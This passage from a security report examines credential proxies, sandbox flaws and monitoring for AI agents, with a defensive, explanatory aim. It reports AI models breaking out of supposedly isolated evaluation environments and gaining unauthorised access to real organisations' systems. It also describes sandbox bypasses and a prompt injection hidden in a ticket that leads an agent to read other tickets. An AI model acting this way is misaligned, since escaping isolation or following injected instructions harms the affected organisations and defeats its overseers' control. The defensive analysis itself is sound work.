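| LiteLLM, a gateway for model calls | From 1.81.16, before 1.83.7 | An outsider reads the gateway's database and the credentials it manages | 1.83.7 |
| Squid, a general web proxy | 3.x to 7.1 | A client's credentials leak | 7.2 |

OpenShell is the closest of these to the credential proxies described earlier. stack.watch's *NVIDIA OpenShell Sandbox L7 REST Network Policy Path Traversal Bypass* (2026) describes the flaw in the table, which affects the rules that could let an agent read a ticket but not delete it. NVIDIA disclosed two more flaws on the same day, 25 August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-65085* (2026) describes one affecting the inference proxy, which handles calls to the model, and lists the same consequences as for the flaw in the table. OSV's *CVE-2026-65091*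 (2026) describes the other, rated 8.8 out of 10, in which a malicious gateway could cause commands to run, so a trusted component can endanger the programs that rely on it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged administrators to install any necessary updates.

The flaw in OpenClaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-62201* rates as medium (4.9), is server-side request forgery again.

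LiteLLM is the best example of the objection to concentration. It keeps a company's keys for model providers in one place, which makes it similar to a sandbox proxy, though it isn't one. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* describes a flaw in LiteLLM's code for checking callers' keys, which an attacker could exploit without a valid key. The maintainers published their advisory on 20 April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the security firm Sysdig found attackers using the flaw within days to read sensitive tables. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* records that by 8 May the flaw was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities under attack.

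A month earlier, on 24 March, two malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available from the Python package index for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The maintainers believe the attack came through Trivy, a tool they used for security scanning. Customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected because it pins its dependencies to fixed versions.

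Pinning versions protected customers in the March LiteLLM incident, but anyone who stayed on a pinned version in the affected range was exposed in the April one. A company that runs a credential proxy therefore has to be slow to accept new releases but quick to install security fixes, so somebody has to read the advisories. Anthropic similarly tells customers to track releases of its tunnel proxy and pin each image by its hash.

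Using older software reduces the risk of such flaws but doesn't remove it. Squid has been in use since the 1990s, yet *Squid Proxy Cache Security Update Advisory SQUID-2025:2* (Jeffries, 2025) lists five major series that failed to remove credentials when handling errors. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62168*, the attack worked even if Squid itself wasn't configured to ask for a password. One of the bugs Ghosh found in Tracekit Box was similar, since an invalid status code made the proxy skip its search for secrets. Error handling gets less use than the normal path, so an operator testing a credential proxy should send it plenty of broken requests and replies.

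### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if traffic gets through when the control breaks, and fails closed if traffic stops. For example, a firewall that can't load its rules fails open if it permits all traffic and fails closed if it blocks all traffic.

The flaw in sandbox-runtime, the open-source sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code, made it fail open. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) explains that the software didn't properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy named no allowed domains. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* says that the software read a setting to block everything as "allow everything". The CIRCL advisory rates the flaw as low severity. That seems too mild for the people it affected, because someone who allows no domains probably wants no network access.

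An empty allowlist can mean "permit nothing" or "nobody has set a restriction". A program that skips its check when the list is empty allows all access, as if no restriction had been set. Designers can avoid the ambiguity by requiring an explicit setting for unrestricted access.

Anthropic released the fix on 26 November 2025, and the advisory followed on 4 December. The researcher Aonan Guan reported another way around Claude Code's network sandbox, and told SecurityWeek that Anthropic patched it silently. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), traffic could have gone to unauthorised destinations. A company that doesn't know a release fixes a vulnerability has less reason to install it quickly, and no reason to check whether anyone exploited the vulnerability.

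The OpenAI and Anthropic tunnels both fail closed in the cases their vendors document. If OpenAI's client loses its connection, requests fail until it reconnects. In Anthropic's tunnel, calls fail if the server certificate has expired. In both cases, the agent can't read tickets, but the failure doesn't expose them.

If a credential proxy for a ticket service crashes, the effect depends on whether the sandbox can connect to the network without it. If the host's firewall blocks every direct connection, the sandbox loses access to the service until someone restarts the proxy. If the operator relied only on proxy environment variables, programs that follow them stop working, but a hostile script can still connect directly, as it could before. The operator can check which case applies by stopping the proxy during a test and trying to connect directly from the sandbox to a harmless outside server.

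Failing closed can make a product unusable, as Anthropic found when any failure at start-up stopped the first version of Cowork, which ran the whole agent in a virtual machine. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, so that the agent could still respond to the user and help with the fault, but the code it runs stayed inside. This is a sensible compromise because only the harmless part keeps working when the virtual machine fails. Without such a compromise, a busy engineer may be tempted to fix an outage by switching off the firewall, which leaves network access open.

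### Isolation failures in 2026

Two AI developers found in 2026 that test environments they believed were isolated had let models reach the internet. In July, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet despite controls that OpenAI assumed would prevent it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations.

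Anthropic had assumed that an outside company's evaluation environment was isolated, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 runs and then tightened its evaluation and monitoring controls.

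These incidents show that a developer can be wrong about its own network, or its supplier's, without noticing. Sandman's engineers found a smaller example of this in pods that had a label but no guard. The two companies' incidents can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would get out, because both had reduced or removed the models' safeguards for the tests.

A network control also can't help if the operator chooses to leave the network open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The UK AI Security Institute, which reported the test on 4 August, had given the model internet access on purpose.

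### What operators can see

When something goes wrong, a company needs records of what the agent did, and a tunnel spreads these across several organisations. Cloudflare can't read the calls in Anthropic's tunnels, but Anthropic says it receives the public address of the machine running cloudflared, a fingerprint of that machine, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of traffic. Cloudflare could therefore tell that a company's agents are busy at two o'clock every night, but not that they are reading tickets. Anthropic says its contract limits what Cloudflare may do with the data.

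The same information would help the company notice the theft of a tunnel token. A second machine with an unfamiliar fingerprint would strongly suggest that someone had copied the token, but the company may not see it. Calls that Anthropic refuses because they come from the wrong organisation don't appear in the company's proxy logs either, so an empty log doesn't prove that nobody has tried to use the tunnel.

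OpenAI's tunnel has a different gap in that, according to OpenAI, it doesn't send its individual requests or its own logins to the Compliance Platform, which large customers use to get records of ChatGPT activity. The separate audit log records when someone creates, changes or deletes a tunnel. If a ChatGPT user calls the ticket tool, the usual record of the app's use still appears, but an investigator needs logs from the company's own machines to match that record to a request inside the company's network.

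The client doesn't record raw HTTP traffic by default. This is reasonable, since a full record would contain customers' tickets and possibly tokens, which an intruder could steal. The ticket MCP server is a better place for the detailed log. It can record the user, tool and ticket number for each call without the ticket's text.

Strong isolation can also hide an agent's activity from the company that uses it. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which detects suspicious programs on employees' computers. Anthropic says this software can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

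Even a complete log may look normal. If an instruction in ticket 4127 makes the agent read another ticket through the proxy, the log shows a successful request with a valid token. An operator could still look for patterns, such as an agent reading all 200 of its team's tickets when it was assigned only one bug. Copying suspicious text into a log or chat channel is also risky because other agents may read it. After Anthropic's staff shared the prompt from their credential-theft exercise on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread to detect any agent that read it.

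Someone also has to receive the alerts and act on the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own technical report, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### One proxy or many copies of a key

Defenders of these designs can reply that a company has a better chance of protecting one component that it reviews, logs and can switch off than keys spread across many sandboxes. A calculation supports them when the agents share a token. Suppose 100 sandboxes each hold a copy of the ticket token, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Moving the token to a proxy reduces the risk if the proxy's chance of leaking it in a year is below 63%.

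The advantage is smaller if each sandbox has a different token. On average, one of the 100 tokens leaks each year. A proxy that holds all 100 and has a 1% chance of a break-in each year also loses one a year on average, but a single break-in exposes all of them. A company that could survive the theft of one developer's token but not of all 100 might reasonably prefer to keep each token in its own sandbox.

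However, scattered keys can also leak together. The malicious versions of Nx took credentials from many developers at once because their machines had all installed the same package. Sandboxes built from one image could be compromised together in the same way. Keeping 100 tokens in 100 sandboxes would then give much less protection than the calculation suggests.

The evidence on how well review works is mixed. Fuzzing found the bugs in Tracekit Box before anyone was known to have exploited them, and an outside user reported the flaw in sandbox-runtime, whose code is public. A company can realistically test one proxy this thoroughly, but not every program an agent might install in a sandbox. However, LiteLLM and Squid also had public code, and people found their flaws only after the affected versions were released.

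Being able to revoke access is a clearer advantage. Archiving a tunnel closes the route at once, but switching off a credential proxy doesn't cancel keys that an intruder has already copied. After a break-in like those at LiteLLM's users, a company has to replace every key in the database, and if it can't list those keys quickly, it will leave some of them working.

These cases show how components fail but not how many credentials each arrangement loses, so they can't settle the argument for every company. They favour a proxy over copies of a shared, long-lived token, but they give much less reason to trust a single gateway that holds permanent keys for everything.

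A company can also limit how many credentials it keeps in one proxy. It could run a separate proxy for the ticket agents that holds no permanent token and requests a short-lived one from another service when a developer starts a job. An intruder in that proxy would get only the tokens in use at the time, and none for the wiki or the cloud account. The service that issues the tokens has to check that the developer has a job running, because otherwise the intruder could request a token in anyone's name.
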